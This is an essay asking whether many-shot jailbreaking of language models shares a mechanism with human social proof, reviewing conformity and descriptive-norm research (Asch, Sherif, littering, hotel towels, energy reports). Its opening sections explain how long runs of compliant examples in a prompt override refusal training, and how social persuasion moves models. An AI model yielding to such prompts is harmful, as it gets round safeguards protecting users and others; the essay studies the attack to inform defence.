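# Social proof, descriptive norms and many-shot jailbreaking: is it the same mechanism?

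## The two effects and the question about them

Social proof is the tendency to take what others do as evidence of what is correct or appropriate. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularised the term in the 1980s, when experimenters had already been studying the tendency in people for about half a century. Many-shot jailbreaking, which is much more recent, gets a language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. The user puts very many examples of an assistant complying before the request. The two effects look alike because in both, a run of behaviour is followed by matching behaviour. Whether they share a mechanism is an open question.

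In a typical human case, a college student sits with half a dozen others and has to say which of three lines is as long as a fourth. The right answer is obvious, but the others name the same wrong line, one after another, and when the student's turn comes he names it too. He does not know that the others are confederates, who pose as participants but act on the experimenter's instructions. Asch (1955) reported in *Opinions and Social Pressure* that about three quarters of the participants in this position went along with the group at least some of the time.

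In a typical case, a chat assistant declines a user's request for something dangerous, but answers the same request when it comes at the end of a very long text in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another. Anthropic's post *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reports that a handful of such examples doesn't override the refusal, but a much longer run can. The company tested up to 256 examples.

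### Terms from the study of people

"Conform" and "comply" are near-synonyms in everyday speech, but psychologists distinguish them. Conforming is moving one's answer or conduct toward that of others, which requires no request, while complying is doing what someone has openly or implicitly asked. Cialdini and Goldstein (2004) draw this distinction in *Social Influence*, a review of the field. For example, choosing the busier of two restaurants because it is busier is conformity, and signing a petition because a stranger asks is compliance. Older writing uses the terms more loosely. Asch wrote of participants who chose "the path of compliance", though nobody in the room had asked them for a wrong answer.

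In many-shot jailbreaking, researchers count compliance, which is whether the model does what the last request asks. The suspected cause is something like conformity, because the examples contain only other answers, with no plea or argument for answering. The question is whether the model complies because it conforms and, if so, whether it conforms the way people do.

People conform for different reasons. In 1955 the psychologists Deutsch and Gerard complained in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* that their colleagues had lumped these reasons together as "group" influence, and proposed a division that the field still uses. Informational influence is following others because one takes their behaviour as evidence about what is true or right. Normative influence is following others to gain their approval or avoid their disapproval. Either can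 occur without the other. A person may say things he does not believe in order to fit in, and he may accept an opponent's word as good evidence without wanting to agree.

Usually, though, the two motives are mixed. Deutsch and Gerard thought both operated in Asch's classroom. Everyone there looks at the same lines and appears to be trying to judge them correctly, so their agreement is strong evidence, and the student also sits face to face with people who might laugh at him. Asch's interviews fit this reading. Some of those who yielded had quickly concluded that they were wrong and the group was right. Others took their disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves and tried to hide it by blending in. Half a century later, Cialdini and Goldstein still described the two motives as hard to separate, both in theory and in experiments. Social proof belongs on the informational side, so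 even a clear case of human conformity is not necessarily social proof.

Norms need a similar division. Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, separated the "is" from the "ought". A descriptive norm is what most people in a group actually do, or what others believe they do. It moves people by the reasoning behind social proof: if everyone does it, it is probably a sensible thing to do, and copying saves the trouble of working out the answer oneself. An injunctive norm is what most people in a group approve or disapprove of, and it moves people through the prospect of social reward or punishment. (The vocabulary has a trap in it. A descriptive norm works largely through *informational* influence, whatever the word "norm" suggests.)

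The two norms usually support the same behaviour. They conflict in a littered car park, where the rubbish is evidence that many people litter even though nearly everyone disapproves of it. Cialdini and colleagues argued that people in such a place follow whichever norm they are focused on at the time.

Many-shot jailbreaking has more in common with the car park littering experiments than with Asch's line experiments. The examples lead the model to break a rule by showing it many cases in which someone else broke it, without misleading the model about a matter of fact. The model's refusal training corresponds roughly to the disapproval of littering, and the examples correspond to the litter. This is only an analogy and establishes nothing about mechanism, but it suggests that experiments on rule-breaking may be a closer comparison than Asch's.

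### How a language model turns a prompt into an answer

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability falls on "Paris". A program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the function again on the longer text. A full answer takes hundreds of steps or more. Models that "reason" before they answer work in the same way, but produce intermediate text first.

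In a chat, the model writes the assistant's reply as the continuation of one long text, which contains the conversation so far and markers separating the user's turns from the assistant's. It has no other memory of the earlier turns. Unlike a person, who knows which things he has said and which things someone merely claims he said, the model receives both as tokens.

The context window is the amount of text a language model can take into account at once. At the start of 2023 it was about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay. By April 2024 some models had windows of a million tokens or more, which Anthropic compares to several long novels. Many-shot jailbreaking depends on this growth, because hundreds of full answers would not have fitted into the earlier windows.

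Developers set the function's weights, the numbers inside it, in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the probabilities fit what comes next. A model at this stage will continue almost any text in kind, including harmful text. Further training turns it into an assistant, and part of this is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Developers supply examples of suitable refusals, or they score the model's replies and adjust the weights toward the replies that score well. Both methods make a refusal the likely continuation after a dangerous request and an answer an unlikely one. Because an answer remains possible, jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards) can exist.

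A model's weights do not change during a conversation, but the text of the conversation can greatly change what the model does. Suppose a user writes out five film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a sixth review with nothing after it. The model will probably continue with the right label, although no instruction has described the task. This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task or pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. The effect ends when the conversation does. Each example in the prompt is called a shot. In the film case a shot is one review with its label, and in the jailbreak it is one question with its answer. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Anthropic's post, describes the attack as "prompting with hundreds of demonstrations of undesirable behavior".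 Anthropic regards the attack as a special case of in-context learning.

Counting refusals is a coarse way to follow such an effect, because a compliant answer can become a thousand times more likely and still be too rare to turn up in a test. Researchers therefore also use the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is minus the logarithm of the probability *p* that the model gives to a particular response:

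NLL = −log *p*

A lower NLL means a more likely response. With natural logarithms, the NLL is about 4.6 for a response with a probability of 1 in 100 and about 0.7 for one with a probability of 1 in 2. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it, so the response's NLL is the sum of the tokens' NLLs.

A power law is a relation in which one quantity varies as a fixed power of another. If the NLL of a harmful response falls with the number of shots *n* as a power law, then

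NLL = *C* · *n*^(−α), and so log NLL = log *C* − α log *n*,

where *C* and α are constants. The second form is the equation of a straight line with slope −α, and for this reason researchers draw such data on log-log axes, where a power law is easy to recognise. To take an invented value, if α were 0.5, four times as many shots would halve the NLL, whether one went from 4 shots to 16 or from 64 to 256.

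### Three candidate answers

"The same mechanism" can mean several things. Brains and language models are built so differently that nobody expects them to match part for part. It is more useful to test whether the two effects respond to the same circumstances. Experimenters can vary how many others there are, who they are, whether someone states the rule, and whether a dissenter breaks the group's unanimity. If these changes strengthen or weaken the effect in models as they do in people, findings about people will carry over to models.

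The model effect may work like social proof, with the examples serving as evidence that answering is appropriate in this setting. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), which Cialdini co-wrote, holds that models respond to social persuasion "the way humans do", and social proof is one of the forms of persuasion it tested. The team says it does not know exactly why, but offers a plausible account. In human writing, a social cue often comes before a certain kind of response, and a model that learns to predict such writing learns the link. Training on human ratings then favours replies that seem polite and cooperative, and may strengthen the habit of complying. None of this requires the model to feel any pressure. The experiments make it believable that models react to social proof, but they do not establish that many-shot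 jailbreaking is an instance of it, because they used short persuasive wording, such as a remark about what other people commonly do, and not hundreds of worked examples.

Many-shot jailbreaking may be closer to the human tendency to act consistently with one's own past behaviour than to social proof, because the examples in the prompt show an assistant, the role the model itself plays, rather than a crowd. Cialdini and Goldstein review much evidence that people try to act consistently with their earlier behaviour and commitments. This tendency is exploited by the foot-in-the-door technique, in which a person who has granted a small request becomes more likely to grant a larger one. Deutsch and Gerard also counted a person's expectations of himself as a source of normative influence. The parallel is imperfect because the person in a foot-in-the-door study did agree to the first request, whereas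 the model need not have produced any of the answers in the prompt.

Mimicry is another possibility. People copy the postures and mannerisms of whoever they are with, apparently without noticing. Cialdini and Goldstein report the explanation that perceiving an act directly activates the same act in the observer, with no inference about whether the act is correct. If many-shot jailbreaking resembled this, the model would copy the examples whether or not they were evidence of how it should respond.

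The remaining possibility is that the effect has no human counterpart. Anthropic found that as the number of shots grows, many-shot jailbreaking follows the same kind of power law as in-context learning on harmless tasks. This suggests that the effect reflects how models use examples in general, in which case the harmful content is incidental and no social process need be involved. The argument is serious but not conclusive on its own, because people also learn tasks from examples, and a model that had absorbed social habits from human writing would still have to express them through its response to the prompt. The effect could therefore be in-context learning and also work like social proof. To rule out a human counterpart, one would have to show that the effect responds to circumstances in a way that no known human process does.

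The answer determines whether findings about how people resist influence can guide the defence of models. Meincke and colleagues argue that more than a century of social psychology research on how people respond to authority, group identity and the example of others bears directly on AI safety. If many-shot jailbreaking works like social proof, then the things that help people hold out against a group, such as a dissenter or a reminder of the rule, are worth trying on a model. If it works like consistency with one's own past conduct, a dissenter may not help, and it would make more sense to mark the answers in the prompt as someone else's. If it has no human counterpart, a measure borrowed from psychology might still succeed, but only by luck, and developers would do better to start from how models process examples. Anthropic's more successful defences in 2024, which classified and modified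 the prompt before it reached the model, did not draw on social psychology.

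## Conformity experiments: what a unanimous group does to one person's answer

### A light that does not move

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif published the first of the classic experiments in 1935. He used the autokinetic effect, an illusion in which a small, stationary point of light seems to move in a completely dark room. People can't judge well how far it moves because they have nothing nearby to compare it with. Sherif sat people about 15 feet from such a light and repeatedly asked them to estimate how far it appeared to move.

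People who made their estimates alone soon settled into a range of their own, and the ranges differed a good deal from person to person. Sherif then put people together in groups of two or three, where each heard the others' estimates. Over several sessions the estimates converged on a common range, although nobody had told the members to agree. Other participants started in a group and kept using the group's range when they later made estimates alone.

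Someone who still uses a group's standard when he sits alone in the dark has no group left to please, so he has probably accepted it as a reasonable way to judge. Rohrer and colleagues retested people in 1954 and could still detect the shared standard a year after it had formed. In 1961 Jacobs and Campbell used confederates to plant an exaggerated standard in a group and then replaced the members one at a time. The inflated estimates lasted for several "generations" of members after the last confederate left, though they drifted back toward what people say when they judge alone. *Influencing and Conforming*, a textbook chapter, gives the usual explanation that informational influence normally ends in private acceptance, a real change of opinion.

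In-context learning leaves no such trace after the conversation ends, but the two effects could still resemble each other while the examples are present.

### Lines that anyone can judge

Sherif's participants had good reason to use one another's estimates, since their own were little better than guesses. Asch wanted to know what happens when a person can plainly see that the others are wrong. He first reported on 50 students in 1951. His fullest account, *Studies of Independence and Conformity* (Asch, 1956), covers 123 male students at three American colleges.

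One of the confederates recruited each participant, telling him that an experiment on vision needed one more person. The participant arrived to find a group waiting, usually of seven to nine people. The confederates left him the second-to-last seat so that he would hear nearly everyone else's answer before giving his own. The experimenter displayed lines on cards, and each person called out which of three lines matched a fourth in length. Each session had 18 comparisons and took about 20 minutes.

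On six of the comparisons, including the first two, the confederates answered correctly, which made them credible. On the other twelve, the critical trials, they all named the same wrong line. The lines were 3 to 8 inches long, and the wrong answers were off by 0.75 to 1.75 inches. Asch had told the confederates to speak firmly but not to argue, look directly at the participant or act surprised at his answers, so the pressure on him came from little more than their answers.

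To find out how hard the task was, Asch had 37 students from another college write down their answers without knowing anyone else's. They were wrong on 0.7% of the critical comparisons, and 35 of them made no mistakes. Participants who sat with the confederates were wrong on 36.8%, an average of 4.4 out of 12. When the confederates gave the right answer, the same participants made only three errors in 738 judgments. The group's wrong answers therefore caused nearly all of the errors.

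People varied widely around the average. Twenty-nine of the 123 never yielded, which was Asch's word for giving a wrong answer under the group's influence. Six yielded on all twelve critical trials, and another 29 yielded on eight to eleven. Most people were also fairly consistent throughout the session. Asch classified people in each half of the session by whether they had yielded at most twice or more often, and 101 of the 123 fell into the same class both times.

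Of the 94 participants who ever yielded, more than half had done so by the second critical trial, and only 7% yielded for the first time in the second half. Errors were slightly more common in the second half, but the difference could have been chance. This looks unlike many-shot jailbreaking, in which a longer run of examples succeeds where a short one fails. But Asch did not conclude that repetition has no effect on people. The group's influence may have been so strong at the outset that repetition could add little, and participants who had already defied the group aloud may have felt bound to continue. His participants also faced only twelve wrong majorities.

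Some of the errors also count against the idea that participants simply copied the group. On half of the critical trials, the confederates picked the worse of the two wrong lines. Participants who went wrong on these trials sometimes chose the other wrong line. They did this in 49 of 178 errors when its length lay between the right answer and the group's answer, but in only 1 of 81 errors when it did not. Asch read these answers as compromises between what the participant saw and what he heard. Copying alone would not produce them, because nobody else had given that answer.

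### What participants said about it

The experimenters interviewed each participant immediately afterwards and revealed the deception only toward the end. Of the 54 people asked whether the others had made them doubt their own accuracy, 70% said yes. Temptation was more closely related than doubt to how often people erred. Among those who erred at most twice, 45% admitted they had been tempted to answer as the others did, compared with 85% of those who erred three or more times.

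Asch thought the most compelling reason people gave for yielding was probably the wish to hide a supposed defect. One man who made ten errors said it "takes a lot of nerve" to oppose a group. A very few participants insisted to the end that every line they had named had looked right to them. When interviewers showed participants some of the same cards again, they judged them all correctly, and several were astonished at the answers they had given fifteen minutes earlier.

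Some participants also contradicted the majority even though they were convinced it was right. They reported what they saw because the instructions had asked them to. One explained that "the experiment required an accurate answer."

These interviews are valuable but not very reliable evidence about motives, because yielding was embarrassing and people minimised it. Of 58 participants asked how often they had gone along with the group against their own first choice, nearly all who had done so gave too low a number, and the average shortfall was four. Asch ruled out ordinary forgetting because poor memory should also have produced some overestimates. He attributed most of the gap to reluctance to admit an unpleasant fact.

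### Taking away the audience

Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate the motives by experiment. If people yield to avoid looking foolish, they should yield less when nobody can see who gave which answer. Anonymity should make little difference if they yield because they take the others' answers as evidence.

Deutsch and Gerard tested 101 students at New York University on Asch's line-judgment task. In the face-to-face version, each participant sat with three confederates. In the anonymous version, four real participants sat behind partitions, answered by pressing buttons and watched lights that supposedly showed the others' choices. An accomplice controlled the lights, and all four participants believed that they were "Subject No. 3", answering after two others. Everyone judged one series with the lines in view and another from memory. The others appeared to give a wrong answer on twelve trials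 in each series, so a participant could make at most 24 errors in the group's direction.

In a third version, participants were still anonymous, but the experimenters told them that their group was one of twenty and that each member of the five most accurate groups would win a pair of Broadway tickets. In further versions, participants wrote down their answer before they saw the others'. Some wrote on a pad and wiped the answer away after each trial, some wrote on an unsigned sheet that they later threw away, and some signed a sheet and handed it in.

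| Version | Participants | Average errors out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Face to face | 13 | 7.08 |
| Anonymous | 13 | 5.92 |
| Anonymous, with a group prize | 15 | 12.47 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an erasable pad | 11 | 3.90 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on an unsigned sheet | 11 | 1.37 |
| Anonymous, own answer first on a signed sheet | 13 | 1.38 |

Anonymity reduced the errors, as the normative account predicts, but only by about a sixth. Deutsch and Gerard concluded that people were also treating the others' answers as evidence about the lines. They pointed out that a person might similarly change his mind if a trusted measuring instrument disagreed with him. This informational influence matters for the comparison with models because it requires a source that seems reliable, but the source need not be able to approve or disapprove.

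The anonymous figure is still not a clean measure of informational influence. Many participants did not realise that their answers were untraceable, so some fear of exposure may have remained. The experiment also had no condition in which people judged alone, so Deutsch and Gerard relied on Asch's control group to show that anonymous participants made more errors than solitary ones. Each version had only 11 to 15 participants, which makes the exact size of any gap uncertain.

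The prize had a much larger effect than anonymity. Errors more than doubled, even though every wrong answer reduced the group's chance of winning. Seven of the fifteen participants in this version mentioned feeling obligated to the others, while nobody in the comparable version without a prize did. Belonging to a group with a common goal thus increased conformity even when conforming worked against that goal.

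At one of Asch's three colleges, the confederates were often the participant's acquaintances and sometimes his friends, whom he would have to face again. The rate of yielding there was 33%, against 43% and 39% at the other two colleges, and the differences were not statistically significant. If normative influence were dominant, yielding should have been most common at the first college. Asch found the result puzzling and noted that this college also put unusual weight on independence, which may have cancelled out the effect of friendship.

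The written answers suggest that people were also influenced by their own earlier conduct. Writing an answer on an erasable pad cut errors by about a third, even though only the writer would know what it said. Writing it on paper nearly eliminated them. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that people who used unsigned sheets felt others might see them, which would explain why a signature made no further difference. Giving in early also seemed to make people give in more readily later. Participants who began with the harder memory series, where it was easier to give in, made 5.7 errors over both series, against 4.1 for those who began with the lines in view.

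### Later replications, with money and opinions at stake

In a 1996 meta-analysis, Bond and Smith pooled 133 line-experiment studies from 17 countries. Conformity in the American studies had declined since the 1950s, and it tended to be higher in collectivist countries than in individualist ones. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports an average error rate of 25% in the 44 studies that followed the original procedure most strictly. This is well below Asch's 37% but far above the error rate of people who judge alone.

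Franzen and Mader ran a replication at the University of Bern in 2021, with five confederates in each group. The final analysis included 202 students, more than in most earlier work. Each student judged ten sets of lines, and the confederates answered six of them wrongly. On those six, the students gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. The rate ranged from 10% on one comparison to 47% on another, and some of the comparisons were deliberately difficult. Nobody in this study judged the lines alone, so one can't say exactly how many mistakes the difficulty itself caused, but almost nobody erred when the confederates were right.

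Asch's participants lost nothing by giving a wrong answer, which might be the only reason they conformed. To test this, Franzen and Mader offered a random half of their students one Swiss franc for each correct answer, on top of the 20 francs that everyone received. The error rate fell to 25%, which means this small payment removed about a quarter of the effect.

The payment discourages one motive for conforming more than the other. A student who goes along only to avoid standing out gives up a franc each time, while a student who believes the group is right expects to earn the franc by following it. The remaining errors may therefore have come from people who trusted the group, or from people to whom fitting in was worth more than a franc. An earlier experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader review, offered some participants 20 dollars for ranking among the most accurate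 in an eyewitness task. The reward cut conformity by about half when the task was easy and raised it when the task was hard. This supports the idea that people use others' answers as evidence, because someone who badly wants to be right and can't tell for himself has more reason to follow those who seem to know.

The Bern students also answered five yes-or-no questions about politics after hearing the confederates answer. Here the experimenters varied at random whether the confederates said yes or no. 72% of the students favoured more power for trade unions when the group favoured it, compared with 29% when the group opposed it. For more federal government power, the figures were 27% and 3%. The average gap over the five questions was 38 percentage points.

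Franzen and Mader call this result astonishingly close to the one for lines, but the two numbers measure different things. The 38 points are the gap between students whom one group pulled toward yes and students whom another group pulled toward no, not the share of people who gave in. The experiment still shows that a unanimous group changes stated opinions as well as judgments of fact, at least on moderate questions that students may not have thought much about.

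Because the students answered aloud, it is less clear whether they changed their opinions or only what they said. Other work suggests that opinions can change. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, cite a study by Levitan and Verhulst in which people's political attitudes stayed changed after they had met a unanimously opposed group. Franzen and Mader report that in Mallinson and Hatemi's own experiment, 38% of participants changed their opinion on a local issue after a face-to-face discussion, compared with 8% of those who received only written information against their view. But the experiment had only 58 participants, and a discussion exposes people to arguments as well as to what others think.

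### Did the participants conform or resist?

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a 2026 critique of how social psychology portrays human nature, argues that Asch's experiments are as much evidence of independence as of conformity. It reports that roughly 68% of answers on the critical trials were independent. The 1956 data give a slightly lower figure, 63%, which still supports the argument. The familiar figure that three quarters of participants conformed includes everyone who yielded even once. Counted the same way, 95% defied the group at least once, though this figure is rarely mentioned.

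Asch (1952) presented the experiments as a correction to a psychology that stressed the "slavish submission" of individuals and neglected their capacity for independence. In the later monograph, Asch wrote that the majority was not "even the strongest force at work", since most answers were correct. The most common number of errors was zero. Textbooks largely left this out. The psychologist Richard Griggs reviewed 20 of them in 2015 and found only one that said most answers had been independent.

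The objection is right about the emphasis, but it doesn't weaken the causal finding. Other people's answers raised the error rate from 0.7% to 36.8%, which is a very large effect however many people resisted it. The objection does rule out treating "a third" as a fixed measure of human conformity. Asch's participants could see the correct line throughout, which made resistance about as easy as it could be. In Sherif's dark room, where people had almost nothing of their own to go on, estimates converged without any confederates. In Asch's later variations, the rate was much lower when only one person opposed the participant or when a single confederate gave the right answer.

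## Descriptive norms: messages about what others do, and the sight of others breaking a rule

Asch's participants heard every other person in the room give an answer. More often, people learn what others do indirectly, such as by reading that most customers have already paid or seeing rubbish on the ground. Psychologists have studied these cases mainly outside the laboratory, on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. In many of the studies, the others were breaking a rule that the participants knew, such as the rule against littering or stealing, which makes these studies a closer comparison for many-shot jailbreaking than Asch's.

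### Litter, and what draws attention to it

Cialdini and colleagues proposed that a norm steers behaviour mainly while a person is paying attention to it, an idea they called focus theory. They first tested it on 139 visitors returning to their cars in a hospital parking garage. Each visitor found a large handbill under the windscreen wiper. There were no bins, so the visitor had to drop the handbill or take it away in the car. The experimenters sometimes covered the garage floor with rubbish and sometimes cleaned it. On the way to their cars, some visitors saw a confederate drop a handbill, while others passed a confederate who just walked by.

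| State of the garage floor | Littered after the confederate walked by | Littered after the confederate dropped a handbill |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 14% | 6% |
| Littered | 32% | 54% |
| Littered (later experiment) | 33% | 45% |
| Litter swept into piles (later experiment) | 29% | 18% |

Seeing the confederate litter seems to have reduced littering on the clean floor, from 14% to 6%. If people simply copied what they saw, it should have increased littering there too. Cialdini and colleagues explained that the falling handbill made people look at the floor, where they saw what most others had done. However, the drop was not statistically significant; only the difference between the confederate's effects on the two floors was.

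The team therefore looked for the same drop elsewhere. At an amusement park, 358 visitors received a handbill just before they turned onto a path where 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills already lay. On the clean path 18% littered, compared with 10% when one handbill was in view and about 40% when there were eight or sixteen. The fall from 18% to 10% was again not statistically significant. In a women's dormitory, the experimenters put fliers in the mailboxes and used a hollowed-out piece of watermelon rind as the single piece of litter. Littering fell significantly, from 10.7% when the floor was clean to 3.6% with the rind there, and was 26.7% when rubbish covered the floor.

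This is the least secure part of the theory. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a teaching text on classic studies, describes a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues. They also found that people's surroundings affected their littering, but in their study even a single piece of litter could lead people to drop more. If they are right, copying is harder to rule out than the 1990 results suggest.

The idea for the swept piles in the table came from an accident. On a windy day, the litter in the garage blew into a neat line against a wall, as if someone had swept it, and almost nobody littered after seeing the confederate do so. Swept litter is evidence that many people litter, but also that somebody objects. In the experiment that followed, seeing the confederate drop a handbill appeared to make visitors more likely to litter when the existing litter was scattered and less likely when it was in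 piles. Neither change was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

Written messages could also draw attention to the injunctive norm. In a library car park, 25% of drivers littered a handbill that advertised art museums, while 10% littered one that asked them not to litter. Littering rates for handbills about recycling, switching off lights and voting fell in between, and were higher when the topic was less related to littering. In three later experiments with 552 adults, Cialdini and colleagues again found that people followed the norm against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it.

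None of this work measured attention directly, because the experimenters could not question people in a car park about what they had noticed. Cialdini and colleagues conceded that a single piece of litter might have reminded people of the rule against littering rather than of how clean everyone else had kept the place. But the swept-litter result is hard to explain as copying, since the confederate did the same thing in both garages.

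### Hotel towels

A written message is an easier way to convey a descriptive norm. *A Room with a Viewpoint* (Goldstein, Cialdini and Griskevicius, 2008) tested this in a mid-priced American hotel. The researchers put a sign in each of 190 bathrooms. Some signs had the standard hotel appeal to reuse towels for the sake of the environment, and the others had a message that almost 75% of guests reuse their towels. Room attendants recorded whether guests reused at least one towel on the first day they could. Among the 433 guests in the analysis, 44.1% of those who got the message about other guests reused a towel, compared with 35.1% of those who got the standard appeal.

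In a second experiment at the same hotel, the researchers varied whether the 75% referred to guests in general, citizens, men and women, or previous guests in the same room. The same-room message produced the highest towel reuse rate, 49.3%, compared with 42.8% for the other three together and 37.2% for the standard appeal. This is odd, because previous guests in a room know no more about towels than other guests do, and a separate group of people rated "guest in a particular room" as the least important of these identities. Goldstein and colleagues suggested that people have learned that local behaviour is usually the best guide to what works locally, and apply this lesson even where it makes no sense. They also suggested that people feel a bond with anyone who shares something unusual with them. They had no data to decide between the two explanations.

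Other researchers had trouble reproducing the results. Bohner and Schlüter (2014, *A Room with a Viewpoint Revisited*) recorded 724 cases in a German hotel, moving the messages from floor to floor every week. Reuse was 81.9% with the norm messages and 83.7% with the standard appeal. It was 78.0% with the same-room message and 85.6% with the one about hotel guests in general, the reverse of the American finding. In a second German hotel, with 204 cases, the norm messages also did no better than the standard one.

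The message didn't help, even though its 75% figure should have been news to most guests. When Bohner and Schlüter asked 64 people nearby to guess the share of guests who reuse towels, the average guess was 46%. This counts against the objection that a norm had little to improve because these Germans already reused their towels more often than the message's 75%.

Bohner and Schlüter also review two other attempts. At an American resort, Schultz, Khazian and Zaleski found that a descriptive norm alone had no effect, even with almost 400 observations per condition, but that combining descriptive and injunctive norms did change behaviour. Reese, Loew and Steffgen counted towels in alpine resorts and found that guests used 1.05 per person per day after the same-room message, 1.63 after the general norm message and 1.32 after the standard appeal. The same-room message did better than the general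 one, but norm messages taken together had no clear advantage over the standard appeal.

Statisticians have since argued over how to interpret the towel studies. In 2016, Scheibehenne and colleagues pooled the observations from seven studies and concluded that the data were 37 times more likely if norm messages work than if they don't. Van der Linden and Chryst (2017), in *No Need for Bayes Factors*, estimated from the same data that about 56% of guests reuse their towels after a norm message, compared with 50% without one, a difference of 6 percentage points with a plausible range of 2.5 to 9.5.

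Carlsson (2017) objected to treating the studies as one, because they had different baseline rates of reuse and split their guests differently between conditions, which can distort the result. With Scheibehenne's method, adding a third study with a weaker effect to the first two raised the combined estimate. When Carlsson let the true effect vary even slightly between hotels, the evidence became inconclusive. He found no sign that journals had published only the successes. Overall, the message may persuade a few guests in a hundred, in some hotels.

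### Electricity use, and messages that backfire

In 2007 Schultz, Cialdini and others left notes on the doors of nearly 300 households in San Marcos, California, comparing each household's electricity use with the neighbourhood average. Households that had used more than average cut their consumption by about 1.2 kilowatt-hours a day, while those that had used less raised theirs by about 0.9. This increase is known as the boomerang effect, in which people who learn that they behave better than most move toward the average.

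The researchers countered this by drawing a face on half of the notes, a smile if the household had used less than average and a frown if it had used more. Among frugal households that received a smile, the increase was smaller, at about 0.2 kilowatt-hours, and not statistically significant. Households with unusually low readings tend to use more later regardless of the note, so the increase alone is weak evidence that the note caused it. The comparison between notes with and without a face is stronger evidence because the notes were assigned at random.

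The boomerang effect matters because we would expect it if people treat the average as information about how much it is sensible to use. But it doesn't seem to happen consistently. In *Do descriptive norms messaging interventions backfire?*, Kuang, Delea and colleagues planned a systematic review because people who already behave well only sometimes behave worse after such messages.

The company Opower turned the idea into a home energy report that compares a household with its neighbours and adds tips for saving energy. In 2011 the economist Hunt Allcott analysed randomised trials covering some 600,000 American households and estimated that the reports cut electricity use by 2.0% on average. The heaviest tenth of users saved 6.3% and the lightest tenth 0.3%, so there was no boomerang effect among the lightest users. The smiling faces on the reports don't appear to be the reason. Allcott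 compared households just on either side of the cut-offs between ratings and found that the rating made no significant difference. The tips may also account for some of the saving. The 2% reduction is small, but the trials were large enough to make it convincing.

*Unpacking Dynamic Norms* (Reintgen Kamphuisen, Bouman and van der Werff, 2026) pooled studies of messages about a changing norm, for example that more and more people are doing something for the environment. Messages that combined a descriptive and an injunctive appeal worked better than descriptive ones alone. This agrees with the results from the resort towels and the California notes, but not with those from Allcott's cut-offs.

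### How large is the average effect?

Reviewers usually express such effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If *d* is 0, the message had no average effect. If *d* is 0.14 and the results are normally distributed, about 56% of the people who received the message did better than the average person who did not.

*A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (Papakonstantinou, Flecke and colleagues, 2025) combined 89 randomised studies of health behaviour, with 85,759 participants in total, and found the same figure of 0.14. Most of the studies used descriptive norms. Correcting for publication bias reduced the estimate to 0.01, with a plausible range from 0.00 to 0.09.

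Publication bias arises because a study that found an effect is easier to publish than one that found none. In a study with few participants, only a large difference reaches statistical significance. So if the small studies in a collection report much larger effects than the big ones, small studies that found no effect are probably missing. Papakonstantinou and colleagues saw this pattern, then fitted several models of how the selection might have worked and gave more weight to those that predicted the data better.

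Some of their results don't fit well with the conclusion that norm messages don't work. The studies with the soundest methods gave a somewhat higher uncorrected estimate, 0.19. The only study of a statewide, 15-month media campaign had a *d* of 0.99, while most of the others tested a single message or letter. The average therefore mostly describes the effect of brief messages, though one campaign isn't enough to establish that repetition explains the larger effect.

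Results are similar for environmental behaviour. Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies. After correction for bias, the effect of comparing people with others fell from 0.077 to 0.008, and the effect on towel reuse fell from 0.168 to 0.023. The corrected estimates depend heavily on the type of correction. Almost all the weight in the main analysis went to a model that attributes the larger effects in small studies to bias. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of this type, the evidence for an average effect across all interventions became inconclusive. Small studies can also have larger effects for reasons other than bias, for instance because the researchers delivered the treatment more carefully.

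Both teams' work followed an earlier dispute about nudges, which are changes in how a choice is presented that leave people free to choose. Norm messages are one kind of nudge. A 2022 meta-analysis of 447 effects put the average effect at 0.43. Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, who produced this figure, describe it as uncorrected for publication bias in their *Reply to Maier et al., Szaszi et al., and Bakdash and Marusich* (2022). *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) corrected for the bias and got 0.04. Another team, led by Szászi, got −0.01, according to Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026).

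Data Colada, a blog on research methods, objected that an average over such different interventions is meaningless. Maier and colleagues agreed in Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder* that the differences between studies are an important issue. Their original letter had already said that "some nudges might be effective" even if the average effect is zero (quoted in PsyPost's *Re-analysis of meta-analysis reveals no evidence for nudging*, 2022).

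Given the corrected averages, a sentence about what most people do is unlikely to have a large effect on most readers. This doesn't contradict Asch's results, because his participants faced the group in person. The short persuasive wording that Meincke and colleagues tested is the closest equivalent, for language models, to a card in a hotel bathroom.

### Signs about theft, and a cheater in the room

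In the studies so far, the message usually described good behaviour as common. People who campaign against a problem often announce how widespread the problem is instead. Cialdini and five colleagues tested such a message in Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park, where visitors carry off pieces of fossilised wood. In a study published in 2006, they placed marked pieces of wood along the paths and counted how many disappeared. Where a sign lamented that many past visitors had taken wood and showed three people doing so, 7.92% of the pieces disappeared. Where a sign asked people not to take any and showed a single thief under a red prohibition mark, 1.67% did.

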